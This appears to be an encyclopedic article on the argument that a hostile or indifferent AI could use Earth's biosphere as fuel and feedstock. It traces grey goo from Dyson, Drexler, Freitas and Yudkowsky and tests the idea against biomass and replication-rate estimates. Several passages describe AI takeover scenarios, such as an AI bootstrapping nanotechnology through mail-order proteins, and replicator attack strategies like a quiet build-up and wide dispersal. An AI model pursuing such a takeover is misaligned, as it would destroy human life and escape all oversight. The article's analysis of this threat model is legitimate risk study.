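# Earth's biosphere and materials as fuel and feedstock for a hostile AI

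## The claim and where it came from

One argument that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill humanity is that it could use living things, and the planet under them, as fuel and raw material. Plants, animals and microbes contain carbon and chemical energy, so machines able to take them apart could build with the carbon and run on the energy. Human bodies contain both, and people also depend on other living things for food and breathable air. An AI that used the living world this way would therefore kill people even if killing them was not one of its goals.

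The best-known scenario for this is "grey goo", in which microscopic self-copying machines turn the living world into more of themselves. The idea is older than the argument about AI, and the people who first described it were mostly thinking of accidents and weapons.

The argument combines two claims. The physical claim is that self-copying machines can consume living matter as fuel and feedstock. The claim about motive is that an AI indifferent to humans would use such machines, or do something equally fatal. An indifferent AI gives human survival no weight, for or against, in its goals. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. Machines might be able to consume a forest, but an AI might have no good reason to use them because better fuel is available elsewhere. Or an AI might have excellent reasons to rebuild the Earth's surface, but do it with excavators and solar panels.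 The term "resource motive" covers any version of the argument in which an AI kills humans because it can use the matter, energy or space they occupy or depend on.

### Machines that copy themselves

A replicator is a machine that builds copies of itself from material and energy in its surroundings. Bacteria do this chemically, and the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could do it in principle. In *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1972) based a forecast about industry on von Neumann's result. He pointed out that computer programs hold instructions and machine tools carry them out, just as DNA and proteins do in a living cell. He imagined a single "egg" machine whose descendants would multiply and specialise until they formed an industrial complex that could build cities and power stations or raise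 chickens.

Dyson warned that self-replicating technology, used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a long survey of the field, names him as perhaps one of the earliest scientists to voice the concern. He did not describe the disaster, and his forecast does not include machines that feed on life. His replicators would be made of iron, aluminium and silicon. They would need no water and would live on sunlight and rock, so he wanted most of them on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, with only a subdued role on Earth. He also assumed that humans would always control the programs.

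A replicator does not inherently need the biosphere. What it consumes depends on what its parts are made of. The link to living matter came later, with a proposal to build replicators from carbon.

Novelists worried about runaway machinery well before Dyson. Freitas and Merkle list writers from the 1910s onward who feared that machine life would get out of control or displace biological life. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a history of such ideas, identifies late nineteenth-century forerunners, including Samuel Butler and George Eliot. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955) is closer to the modern AI argument than most of the nanotechnology literature. In it, a network of automatic factories goes on stripping the planet of minerals after a war because the survivors cannot tell it that the war is over. The factories collect raw material without hostility toward the survivors,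 and nobody has set a limit on the network as a whole.

### Drexler's omnivorous "bacteria"

In *Engines of Creation*, the book that made nanotechnology famous, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1986) applied the idea of a replicator at the scale of molecules. His machine would build molecules by placing atoms or small groups of atoms mechanically instead of letting them react in solution, a method now called mechanosynthesis. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, he gave a generous estimate of a billion atoms for a complete replicator. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in a thousand seconds, about the time a bacterium needs under good conditions. If every copy also replicated, one machine in a bottle of chemicals would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours.

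Drexler described two ways artificial organisms could destroy the biosphere. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than ordinary solar cells could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Only the "bacteria" clearly consume living things. The "plants" would starve them by taking their light and space, so this scenario doesn't assume that biomass is good feedstock.

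For Drexler, the name "grey goo" emphasized that a replicator able to wipe out life might still be less interesting than one species of crabgrass. The machines need not be grey or gooey. They would succeed by being tough and copying themselves quickly, which would not show that anything valuable had replaced what they destroyed.

### April 2000

For most of the next fourteen years, the warning stayed among people who followed nanotechnology. Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much larger public with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*. The essay grouped robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as technologies "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The essay's worst case for nanotechnology was grey goo. According to the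 technology news site The Register (2000), Joy also feared deliberate uses confined to one region or aimed at a genetically distinct population.

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, responded with calculations in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He cited Joy's essay in his first reference and observed that nobody had yet worked out the risk systematically. The paper is dated April 2000, though its notes include messages from early May. Freitas preferred the term "global ecophagy" to "grey goo", and used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of an ecosystem by replicating machines. He also gave a physical reason for replicators to target living things in particular, which Dyson's version lacked.

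Many proposed nanomachines would consist mostly of diamondoid, a family of stiff, carbon-rich, diamond-like materials. Carbon is scarce in ordinary rock but plentiful in organisms. Organisms also store energy that a machine can release, which most rock does not. Freitas therefore described biomass as an ore that such machines would mine for both carbon and energy. He noted that machines made of sapphire or titanium carbide would pose less of a direct threat to life, because their main ingredients are in the Earth's crust. He concluded from his calculations that fast ecophagy would be detectable by its heat, and that slow ecophagy would leave time for a defence.

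Freitas thanked ten people for comments on earlier versions of the manuscript, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the chapter that combines the technology of grey goo with the worry about AI motives.

### The sentence about atoms

Yudkowsky (2008) published that chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, when he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group in Palo Alto. He had been distinguishing indifference from malice for some time. The abstract of his earlier *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* contrasts safe AI with uncaring AI, and helpful AI with hostile AI.

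The chapter's best-known sentence is "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." In the chapter, it comes at the end of a chain of assumptions and depends heavily on them, though people often repeat it as a free-standing argument.

Yudkowsky begins with an AI that thinks perhaps a million times faster than people do. Its ability to act on the physical world would be limited by the slowness of human hands and deliveries, so he supposes that it would look for what he calls rapid infrastructure, a means of changing the world quickly and on a large scale. In his example, the AI works out how proteins fold, has commercial laboratories make custom molecules and send them by courier, and builds up from simple protein machinery to molecular nanotechnology, which might take about a week. He calls this sequence his own speculation and adds that a smarter mind would probably find a better route.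 He argues that nanotechnology suits the purpose because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of precise parts from which the machinery can copy itself.

By the time the sentence appears, Yudkowsky has already supposed that the AI has molecular nanotechnology or something equally fast, and that it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system without opposition. The argument from indifference, in its shortest form, is his claim that the result is fatal unless the AI's criteria for choosing an arrangement include the effect on people and other living things.

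Yudkowsky's sentence assumes much less about biology than Freitas's paper, which needed living matter to be an unusually good raw material. Yudkowsky's AI is rearranging everything, so it would use human atoms along with those of the asteroids, whether or not flesh is a rich source of anything. This makes the motive more general, but it also invites the obvious objection that human bodies are a vanishingly small part of the solar system, and an AI could leave them alone and lose little. An AI with no concern at all for people would not give up even that little, so the objection holds only if the AI has some reason to spare them, such as a slight regard for human life or an expected benefit from doing so.

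Indifference to humans does not by itself give an AI a reason to act, since the AI might be just as indifferent to rearranging matter. The argument also needs instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-protection. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and one that wanted to make paperclips could both use more energy and material. The AI's goal, whatever it is, then provides the reason to act, and indifference removes a reason for restraint.

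Quotations of the sentence tend to leave out the chapter's second purpose. Yudkowsky treats absolute power as a conservative engineering assumption. A designer should ask what an AI would do if nothing could stop it, because a design that would hurt people under those conditions is faulty even if they never arise. Read this way, the passage is a test for designs as well as a scenario, and showing that nanotechnology is infeasible would weaken only the scenario.

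### Accident, attack and use by an AI

Drexler and Freitas wrote mainly about accidents and deliberate human attacks, and many later discussions borrow their picture for AI without adjusting it.

In an accident, replicators escape from a laboratory or factory, or somebody builds them without proper limits, and they copy themselves unchecked in the open. This was Drexler's main worry in 1986. Freitas thought it a weak one, arguing that a machine able to digest every sort of organism would be extremely hard to design and so was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". He thought it would take either long, purposeful effort or deliberate experiments in artificial life. Drexler later played down the danger. He and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published a paper on "safe exponential manufacturing", which the Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms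 Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented as an answer to an overactive fear. The same month, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported his view that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, although the laws of physics allow runaway ones.

Careful engineers can also make accidents rarer. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, issued guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped draft. Under them, no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers could make the machines depend on a "vitamin" not found in nature, or encrypt their blueprints so that any copying error turns them into nonsense.

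In the attack that Freitas considered hardest to counter, the replicators first multiply as quietly as possible, living off whatever is around them, and then stop copying and turn to destruction. Living matter is fuel and feedstock only during the build-up, because the attacker's aim is to destroy it, and turning all of it into machines would waste time. Freitas still gave defenders good odds during the build-up if they had prepared and their technology was as good as the attacker's. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about defence in general, since a weapon usually takes less sophistication than a shield against it. He said that he would greatly prefer a reliably benevolent AI to arrive before nanotechnology did.

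An AI would use replicators as tools for some further goal, so the result might look nothing like goo. The machines could turn a landscape into computers or power plants and then stop. (A person ordering an AI to design a weapon counts as an attack, since the aim is still human.) Freitas's reason for discounting accidents does not apply here, because a capable AI would supply the purposeful effort that an accident lacks. His assumption that defenders are equally equipped also fails if the AI is far ahead of everyone else. His physical arguments apply much better, because a replicator that builds with carbon has to find carbon, and one that runs hot heats its surroundings, whoever designed it.

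An AI takeover is an event in which AIs acting against their developers' intentions gain effectively all power over the world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI uses the same nanotechnology to take power and then, almost immediately, to put the planet's matter to use. But an AI might instead take power through software, persuasion or ordinary weapons and turn to the Earth's resources years later, when no human defenders would be left to watch for the heat.

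## How much energy and material the biosphere holds

Freitas's replicators would mine living things for carbon and energy. How much an AI would gain by doing this depends on how much of each the biosphere holds and how much is available elsewhere. Scientists have estimated most of these quantities, some to within a few per cent, and comparing them requires very few assumptions about nanotechnology.

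### Why rock is a poor fuel

Carbon makes up about 23% of the human body by weight, a share that Freitas took as typical of life, but only about 0.03% of the Earth's crust. A machine would have to process about 700 kilograms of average rock to get as much carbon as there is in one kilogram of living tissue.

Rock is an even worse energy source. Freitas estimates that radioactive decay in a cubic metre of ordinary crust releases at most about a quarter of a millionth of a watt. The nanomachine designs he considered typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery. At those rates, one cubic metre of machines would need the radioactive heat of nearly 400 cubic kilometres of rock. Heat from the Earth's interior adds only about 0.05 watts per square metre at the surface, a tiny fraction of what sunlight delivers.

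Most rock won't burn either. Burning means combining with oxygen, and the elements in most rocks have already done that. Some iron minerals can still take up more oxygen, but the reaction yields only about 0.75 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 16 for glucose. Plants use sunlight to build compounds like glucose from carbon dioxide and water, and the air contains plenty of oxygen to burn them. Freitas calculated that burning a mass of glucose equal to the entire biosphere would use about 0.5% of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

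### Where the carbon is

Freitas put the carbon in living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 1,100 billion tonnes. The best current estimate is about half that, at 550 billion tonnes, uncertain by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) reached this total by using hundreds of studies to estimate the carbon in every kingdom of life. Even the top of its range, about 940 billion tonnes, is below Freitas's figure.

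Later work lowered the total slightly, to around 500 billion tonnes of carbon. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) cut the estimate for bacteria and archaea (both single-celled microbes) from about 80 to 30 billion tonnes. New estimates for trees are consistent with the census figure of 450 billion tonnes for all plants. *The global distribution and drivers of wood density* gives 374 billion tonnes for trees alone, and *Integrated global assessment of the natural forest carbon potential* gives 367 from ground measurements and 394 from satellites.

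The census also changes the estimated makeup of the biosphere. Freitas thought that bacteria might make up nearly half of all biomass, much of it in soil and deep rock. After the revision, bacteria and archaea together account for about 6%. Most of the rest is plants, and stems and tree trunks make up about 70% of plant biomass, so a machine that fed on the biosphere would consume mostly wood. Animals hold about 2 billion tonnes of carbon. All marine life holds about 6 billion tonnes, compared with 470 billion for life on land.

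The other large stocks of carbon are not alive. The table gives Freitas's figures for them and compares each with the 2018 census as a ratio.

| Stock of carbon | Carbon (kg) | Multiple of living carbon in the census | Will it burn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things (Bar-On and colleagues) | 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 | Yes |
| Living things (Freitas) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | Yes |
| Atmosphere, mostly carbon dioxide | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 1 | Almost none |
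| Carbon dioxide dissolved in the oceans | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 70 | No |
| Methane hydrates and gas under the seabed | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | about 20–40 | Yes |
| Petroleum | 1–3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.2–0.5 | Yes |
| Coal | 1–2 × 10¹⁶ | about 20–40 | Yes |
| Crustal rock, mostly carbonates | about 10¹⁹ | about 20,000 | No |

Freitas's figure for the carbon in the atmosphere is too low. It matches the result of treating carbon dioxide's share of the air by volume as its share by weight. Percentages in *Electrical energy storage with engineered biological systems* imply about 860 billion tonnes of carbon (8.6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms), which is more than all living things contain.

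Carbon dioxide and carbonate rock are useful only as material, not as fuel, because their carbon has already combined with oxygen. Turning carbon dioxide into a kilogram of diamond would take at least 33 megajoules. Coal and methane supply both carbon and energy, as biomass does, and there is far more of each than there is biomass. Biomass is easier to reach because it lies in the open air across most of the land, where a small machine can consume it without a mine or a drill. Freitas doubted that replicators could live on hydrocarbons deep underground, since there is no oxygen there to burn them with, but an AI running ordinary mines could bring the fuel to the surface.

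### A square metre of land

Freitas compared the fuel on a patch of land with the sunlight that falls on it. He assumed about 10 kilograms of living matter per square metre and 10 megajoules per kilogram, for a total of 100 megajoules per square metre. Visible sunlight at noon on a clear day supplies 100 to 400 watts per square metre, or about 10 megajoules at most over eight hours. This living matter therefore holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The same ratio appears in later arguments that an indifferent AI would burn the biosphere.

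Newer figures roughly confirm the estimate. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) gives 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon in biomass. The census finds 470 billion tonnes of carbon on land, which works out to about 110 megajoules per square metre. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface at about 90 quadrillion watts. Averaged over day, night and weather, that is 176 watts per square metre, or about 15 megajoules a day. Land biomass therefore holds about seven days' worth of sunlight, close enough to ten for a rough estimate.

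Biomass varies widely from place to place. According to *Integrated global assessment of the natural forest carbon potential*, the tropics hold 69% of living tree biomass and drylands about 1%. The energy stored in a rainforest would therefore equal many more days of sunlight than the average, and the energy stored in a desert almost none.

The ratio also compares a stock of plants that can be burned only once with a flow of sunlight that arrives every day. Sunlight delivers as much energy as the plants held in about a week, and about fifty times as much in a year. A solar panel that turns a fifth of the light into electricity would take about five weeks to match the heat from burning the plants it replaced. It would take less time to match the output of an engine running on those plants, because the engine would waste much of the heat.

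The energy stored in living matter is also slow to replace. Schramski and colleagues estimate that living matter holds 1.9 × 10²² joules and that photosynthesis stores about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year. At that rate, replacing the whole stock would take roughly ten years, and only if enough plants survived to maintain the rate.

A one-off store of fuel could still be valuable if an AI could use it immediately. Machines built with energy from a forest could start collecting sunlight sooner than machines that had to wait for their first solar panels. The tenfold ratio is much better evidence for a head start than for a lasting supply.

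### The whole biosphere

Freitas estimated that Earth's biomass holds about 10²³ joules, multiplying its mass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms by the energy content of wood, 19 megajoules per kilogram. He also put the sunlight that Earth receives at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. Although he did not compare the two, his figures imply that the biosphere holds about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in six and a half days.

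That is too high, because the calculation mixes wet and dry matter. Dry wood yields 19 megajoules per kilogram, but Freitas's 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms includes water. He got that mass by dividing the carbon in living things by 23%, the carbon share of a whole human body. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that living matter weighs about twice as much wet as dry, so about half of Freitas's mass is water, which gives no heat. His total should be nearer 5 × 10²² joules. His calculation for a square metre avoids the problem because it uses 10 megajoules per kilogram, which is about right for wet matter.

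The newer census cuts the total again, by more than half. Elhacham and colleagues put the dry weight of all living things at 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which gives 2.1 × 10²² joules at 19 megajoules per kilogram. Schramski and colleagues calculated a similar 1.9 × 10²² joules from carbon instead of dry weight. The biosphere therefore holds about as much energy as 1.3 days of sunlight, by Freitas's figure for sunlight.

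His figure includes roughly all the light that strikes the planet, even what clouds and ice reflect back to space. *Solar-driven water-splitting provides a solution to the energy problem underpinning climate change* gives a lower average of about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, which would make the time about two days. Counting only the light that reaches the surface raises it to two and a half days. These planetary figures are smaller than the seven days for a square metre of land because the oceans receive most of the sunlight but hold only about 1% of the biomass.

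People use about 20 trillion watts, so burning the biosphere could still supply the present world economy for about thirty years. The biosphere holds roughly half as much energy as the recoverable fossil fuel, which Schramski and colleagues put at under 4 × 10²² joules. They also argue that nothing can replace living biomass, because people need it for food and a habitable climate, but a machine running on sunlight would need neither.

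The biosphere probably couldn't even supply all the energy needed to turn itself into machines. Freitas suspected as much, since diamond-like material stores more energy than the matter it would come from. He cited an estimate by Drexler that building a kilogram of such material would release about 100 megajoules as waste heat, unless the designers had made saving energy a priority. Biomass yields about 35 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. If the machines were pure carbon, replicators would have to burn nearly three kilograms of carbon to build with one, and only about a quarter of the carbon in living things could end up in machines. The rest would go into the air as carbon dioxide. Replicators that wasted much less energy, or that also ran on sunlight, could use more of it. (Shortages of other elements could slow them down as well.)

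### Human bodies

*Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* adds up the energy in the fat and protein of each body part. The total for a 66-kilogram man is about 144,000 kilocalories, or 600 megajoules, roughly the energy in 18 litres of petrol. That is about 9 megajoules per kilogram, similar to fresh wood.

Eight billion such men would hold 4.8 × 10¹⁸ joules. The real population holds less, because many people are children and the same study gives a boy under four less than a tenth of the adult figure. The Earth receives 4.8 × 10¹⁸ joules of sunlight in about 27 seconds by Freitas's figure, or 53 seconds counting only what reaches the surface. Burning every human body would power the world economy for less than three days.

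The carbon in human bodies is just as insignificant. The census by Bar-On and colleagues puts it at about 0.06 billion tonnes. According to *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, the census assumed that animals are 70% water and that carbon makes up half of the dry remainder. On those assumptions, 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon corresponds to about 400 million tonnes of people, or 50 kilograms each, which is plausible for a population that includes children. Freitas's higher carbon share would raise the carbon total to about 0.09 billion tonnes. On either figure, people hold less than 0.02% of the carbon in living things and about a millionth of the amount in seawater, coal and undersea methane.

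An indifferent AI might still take even this little, but one looking for energy or carbon would have little reason to start with people.

### Sunlight, land and rock

If Yudkowsky's sentence is taken literally, the human atoms it mentions would supply almost no fuel or feedstock. The rest of the biosphere would supply more, but every year sunlight brings the Earth's surface about 150 times as much energy as the whole biosphere holds.

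An AI could get far more material from the ground than from living things. By Freitas's figures, the top kilometre of the continents has a mass of about 4 × 10²⁰ kilograms, some 180,000 times the wet weight of all living things. The whole planet has nearly three billion times the mass of its biosphere, though using most of that would mean taking the Earth apart. Rock would suit solar-powered machines like Dyson's much better than it would suit Freitas's replicators, which are built from carbon.

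Human industry already builds mostly with rock. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that the mass of buildings, roads, machines and other objects people have made overtook the dry mass of all living things around 2020. People were adding about 30 billion tonnes a year, mostly concrete, gravel and other mineral materials.

By the same estimate, people have also destroyed about half the world's plant matter since farming began. They burned some as fuel and built with some, but Elhacham and colleagues and Schramski and colleagues both attribute the loss mainly to changes in land use. Farmers who cleared forests for crops removed the trees because they needed the land and sunlight.

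An equal share of the Earth's land would be nearly two hectares per person. In about three minutes, sunlight delivers as much energy to that area as a person's body contains. An AI that wanted energy would therefore gain far more by taking the land people use for settlements and farms than by taking their bodies.

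## How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

Drexler thought that omnivorous replicators could destroy the biosphere in days. Freitas calculated that they could do it in about two hours if only their copying speed limited them. Both figures come from repeated doubling, which produces enormous numbers of machines as long as they never run short of fuel or feedstock.

In Drexler's 1986 example, a replicator that copies itself every 1,000 seconds becomes more than 68 billion replicators in ten hours. In the passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint, Drexler estimates that each arm needs about a million atoms, a simple computer about 100 million, and the whole machine less than 150 million. He then raises the total to a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Without that margin, the replicator would copy itself in 150 seconds instead of 1,000.

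Drexler added that the machines would together weigh a ton in less than a day. If each machine contains a billion carbon atoms, it weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and at the same rate of copying the machines would outweigh the Earth after about 38 hours. That is impossible, and Drexler's figures are conditional on the bottle of chemicals not running dry. In a later version of his example, also in Freitas and Merkle, the replicators float in a special chemical bath. They number trillions in little more than ten hours and stop copying when the chemicals run out.

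The bath also supplies the right ingredients in a form the machines can use immediately. Replicators in a forest would have to find, break down and sort their ingredients.

### Freitas's two hours

Freitas started with the smallest replicator he thought plausible, a machine of about 70 million atoms. Its mass would be 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, about the same as that of the smallest cells able to live independently. He assumed that the population would grow exponentially:

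M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here M₀ is the mass of the first replicator, and M(t) is the total mass of replicators after time t. The replication time, τ, is the time a replicator needs to make its own mass in new replicators. Growth ends when the carbon runs out, so Freitas capped the replicators' total mass at the mass of carbon in the biosphere, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, or 23 percent of the biosphere's mass.

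The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 76, so conversion takes about 76 replication times. If the replication time τ is 100 seconds, conversion takes about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Almost all the destruction would come at the end. After an hour, the machines would together weigh about seven grams. After two hours, they would have less than 3% of their final mass, and they would add the rest in the next six minutes or so.

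The two-hour estimate depends mostly on the 100 seconds assumed for τ, which is a guess about a machine that nobody has built. The time is directly proportional to τ, so conversion would take 21 hours if τ were 1,000 seconds and two and a half months if it were a day. The starting mass matters less. Beginning with a kilogram of machines instead of a single one would cut the time to just under an hour. The mass of the biosphere is the only one of the three inputs that has been measured, and it hardly affects the result. The newer census puts the carbon in living things at about half of Freitas's figure, which shortens the conversion by little more than a minute.

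The formula also describes machines that put each new part to work as soon as they finish it. Freitas thought it would usually be more practical to finish a whole machine before putting it to work. The population would then double once per replication time. At 100 seconds per doubling, the 109 doublings needed to reach its final mass would take about three hours.

Exponential growth also requires every machine to have biomass within reach. In a crowded patch, the machines in the middle would soon run out, and only those at the edge could keep copying themselves. If the edge advanced at a steady speed, the area they covered would grow with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. Freitas therefore specified a population distributed evenly over the biosphere, although his calculation starts with a single machine in one place.

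### Where the 100 seconds comes from

Freitas's replicator has two arms of a type Drexler designed on paper. Each arm contains 4 million atoms, not counting its support, power supply and controls. The tip moves at one centimetre a second and each trip is ten millionths of a millimetre long, so the arm can make a million placements a second. If each placement added one atom, two arms would need 35 seconds to place 70 million atoms. A minimum replication time of about 100 seconds therefore leaves some time for the other steps.

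Drexler calculated that a general molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas argued that a replicator could be faster because it would only have to copy itself. Adding arms would not necessarily speed it up, since it would have to copy those too. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall considers a second constructor that doubles both the machine's building speed and its complexity, so the growth rate stays the same. Specialised constructors can raise the growth rate because they are simpler and faster, but only if they all stay busy.

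Freitas also considered moving the arms a hundred times faster, which might reduce τ to one second and the whole conversion to 76 seconds. He thought this was probably unachievable. Faster arms waste much more energy as heat, which makes small parts vibrate, wear out and give wrong readings. A machine that has to place tens of millions of atoms correctly can't tolerate many wrong readings. In his example, a force sensor ten nanometres across would give a wrong reading 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% at 500 kelvin (about 230°C) and 16% at 1,000 kelvin.

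Soon after Freitas's paper appeared, Hal Finney praised its numbers in a mailing-list reply, *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), but called the 76-second figure one of its "more extravagant extrapolations". Finney linked the figure to Drexler's most energy-efficient designs, but in Freitas's calculation it comes from moving the arms very fast, which would make a machine less efficient.

The 100 seconds may be optimistic too. Freitas describes the basic machine as two arms and a simple computer. Equipment for digesting wood, leaves and bacteria would add atoms to copy, and digestion would take time. Freitas doubted that a replicator able to eat every kind of living matter could be much simpler than his 70-million-atom machine, so the 100 seconds is better read as a minimum than as an estimate for a working design.

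### What bacteria manage

Biologists can calculate a similar minimum doubling time for living cells. Cells make their proteins with molecular machines called ribosomes, which also make the protein parts of new ribosomes. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a ribosome contains about 7,400 amino acids, the units of protein, and adds about 21 a second to the protein it is building. It would need about six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome, according to *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*. No *E. coli* cell can double faster than that, and the fastest doubling time in the laboratory is 20 minutes. Most of the cell is not ribosome, and *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems* finds that adding parts that cannot copy themselves usually lengthens the minimum doubling time.

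The fastest known bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, has a generation time of less than ten minutes, according to *Rationally designed chromosome fusion does not prevent rapid growth of Vibrio natriegens* (Ramming, Stukenberg and colleagues, 2024). *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives the time as 9.4 minutes in a rich broth. Freitas's figure of 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest known bacteria is therefore too slow. With a τ of 100 seconds, his continuously growing population of replicators would double every 69 seconds, about eight times as fast as *V. natriegens*.

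The record growth rate among bacteria doesn't show that replicating eight times faster is impossible. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) compared growth rates in nearly 1,000 species and argued, in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size*, that natural selection has made the fastest bacteria about as fast as their ribosomes allow. A machine that assembled its parts faster than ribosomes build proteins would have a different limit.

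Bacteria grow much more slowly outside the laboratory. Biologists can rarely time them there directly, so *The distribution of bacterial doubling times in the wild* (Gibson, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) estimated their doubling times from mutation rates. Dividing the number of mutations a species accumulates per year in nature by the number it acquires per generation in the laboratory gives the number of generations per year. By this estimate, *E. coli* doubles about every 15 hours, 45 times its best laboratory time, though the standard error is nearly eight hours. For the other four species assessed this way, the slowdown ranged from less than twofold to fiftyfold. The paper estimated that the median species of bacteria doubles about every seven hours in the wild.

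Wild bacteria often run short of food they can digest, but the replicators in these scenarios can supposedly digest anything. That ability would probably slow them down. The computer scientist Nick Szabo points out in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials* that bacteria rely on other organisms for much of what they need, and that lichens, which may be the simplest self-sufficient replicators, grow slowly. He suspects that generality and speed trade off in any replicator. Bacteria also grow faster in a rich broth than in one containing only simple minerals, because the rich broth supplies molecules they would otherwise have to make.

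Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk came from simple replicators that feed on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt. Vehicles would spread these machines along the roads. He estimated the world's road asphalt at 3 × 10¹³ kilograms. That is less than 1% of the mass of the biosphere, but replicators that fed on it could still do enormous damage.

### Getting around the planet

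Replicators that start in one place have to cross the world before they can consume all of it. Freitas estimated the minimum time from the speed of the machines, v, the number of places where somebody releases them, N, and the radius of the Earth, R:

t ≥ √(4πR²/N) ÷ v

The square root is the width of the area that the machines from each site must cover. For v, Freitas used ten metres a second, which is roughly the average wind speed and about the fastest such tiny machines could fly under their own power. With one release site, the formula gives about 26 days, which he rounded up to 30. Because N, the number of sites, is under the square root, a hundred times as many sites would cut the time only tenfold.

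| Release sites | Minimum time to spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days |
| 100 | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 6 hours |
| 1 million | 40 minutes |
| 100 million | 200 seconds |

The machines would have to start from about 90,000 evenly spaced sites to spread in the 7,600 seconds that copying requires. An accidental escape from a laboratory would start from one site, so it could not consume the biosphere in two hours however fast the machines copied themselves. It would need most of a month even if a steady wind carried the machines in every direction. An attacker, human or AI, could grow the seed machines first and then scatter them from aircraft, as Freitas suggested. Growing a million of them would take less than half an hour at his replication time. Delivering them would take much longer, and the times in his table include neither step.

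Freitas concluded that the need to spread would not by itself stop replicators from converting the biosphere in 1,000 seconds or less, if they started from enough sites. He also expected the uneven distribution of carbon and sunlight to slow them in many places, but did not calculate by how much. He mentioned that replicators might join into larger craft and fly at 100 to 1,000 metres a second. This would require a considerably more sophisticated machine than the one whose replication time he had estimated.

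### Missing elements

A replicator also needs elements other than carbon. Freitas compared the composition of several of Drexler's designs for nanomachine parts with that of the human body, which again stands in for all life, and that of the Earth's crust. For each element, he divided its share in the parts by its share in whichever of the two sources is richer in it. The result is the factor by which a shortage of that element would lengthen the replication time.

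| Element | Share of machine | Share of human body | Share of crust | Replication time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | 3.65–7.98% | 0.197% | 0.052% | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.77% | 0.004% | 0.030% | up to 26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.56–25.19% | 1.30% | 0.005% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.43% | 0.706% | 0.118% | up to 13 |
| Carbon | 19.87–57.71% | 22.9% | 0.032% | 1–3 |
| Silicon | 4.13–52.60% | 0.026% | 27.7% | 1–2 |

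Sulphur would slow the replicators most. To build one kilogram of machinery, they would have to extract all the sulphur from 19 to 41 kilograms of flesh. At the top of that range, the replication time rises from 100 seconds to 4,100 seconds and the whole conversion takes about three and a half days, close to Drexler's original estimate. A lack of iron similarly limits plankton growth in parts of the open ocean.

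The sulphur shortage would also limit the total mass of machines that the biosphere could yield, though Freitas did not calculate this limit. If the machines got all their sulphur from living things, they could reach only about 2% to 5% of the biosphere's mass, instead of 23%. To reach 23%, they would have to get the rest of their sulphur from soil and rock.

Even these figures are probably too generous for a biosphere made mostly of plants, because organisms keep much of their sulphur and nitrogen in protein, and wood contains very little protein. If the replicators had to rely on average rock for sulphur, they would take 70 to 150 times longer to replicate, and conversion would take between six days and two weeks.

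But the sulphur requirement comes from designs that weren't intended for ecophagy. Freitas thought that a careful choice of materials could minimise shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. He also thought it possible in theory, though very difficult, to build a replicator almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Such a design would remove the sulphur limit.

### Regrowth

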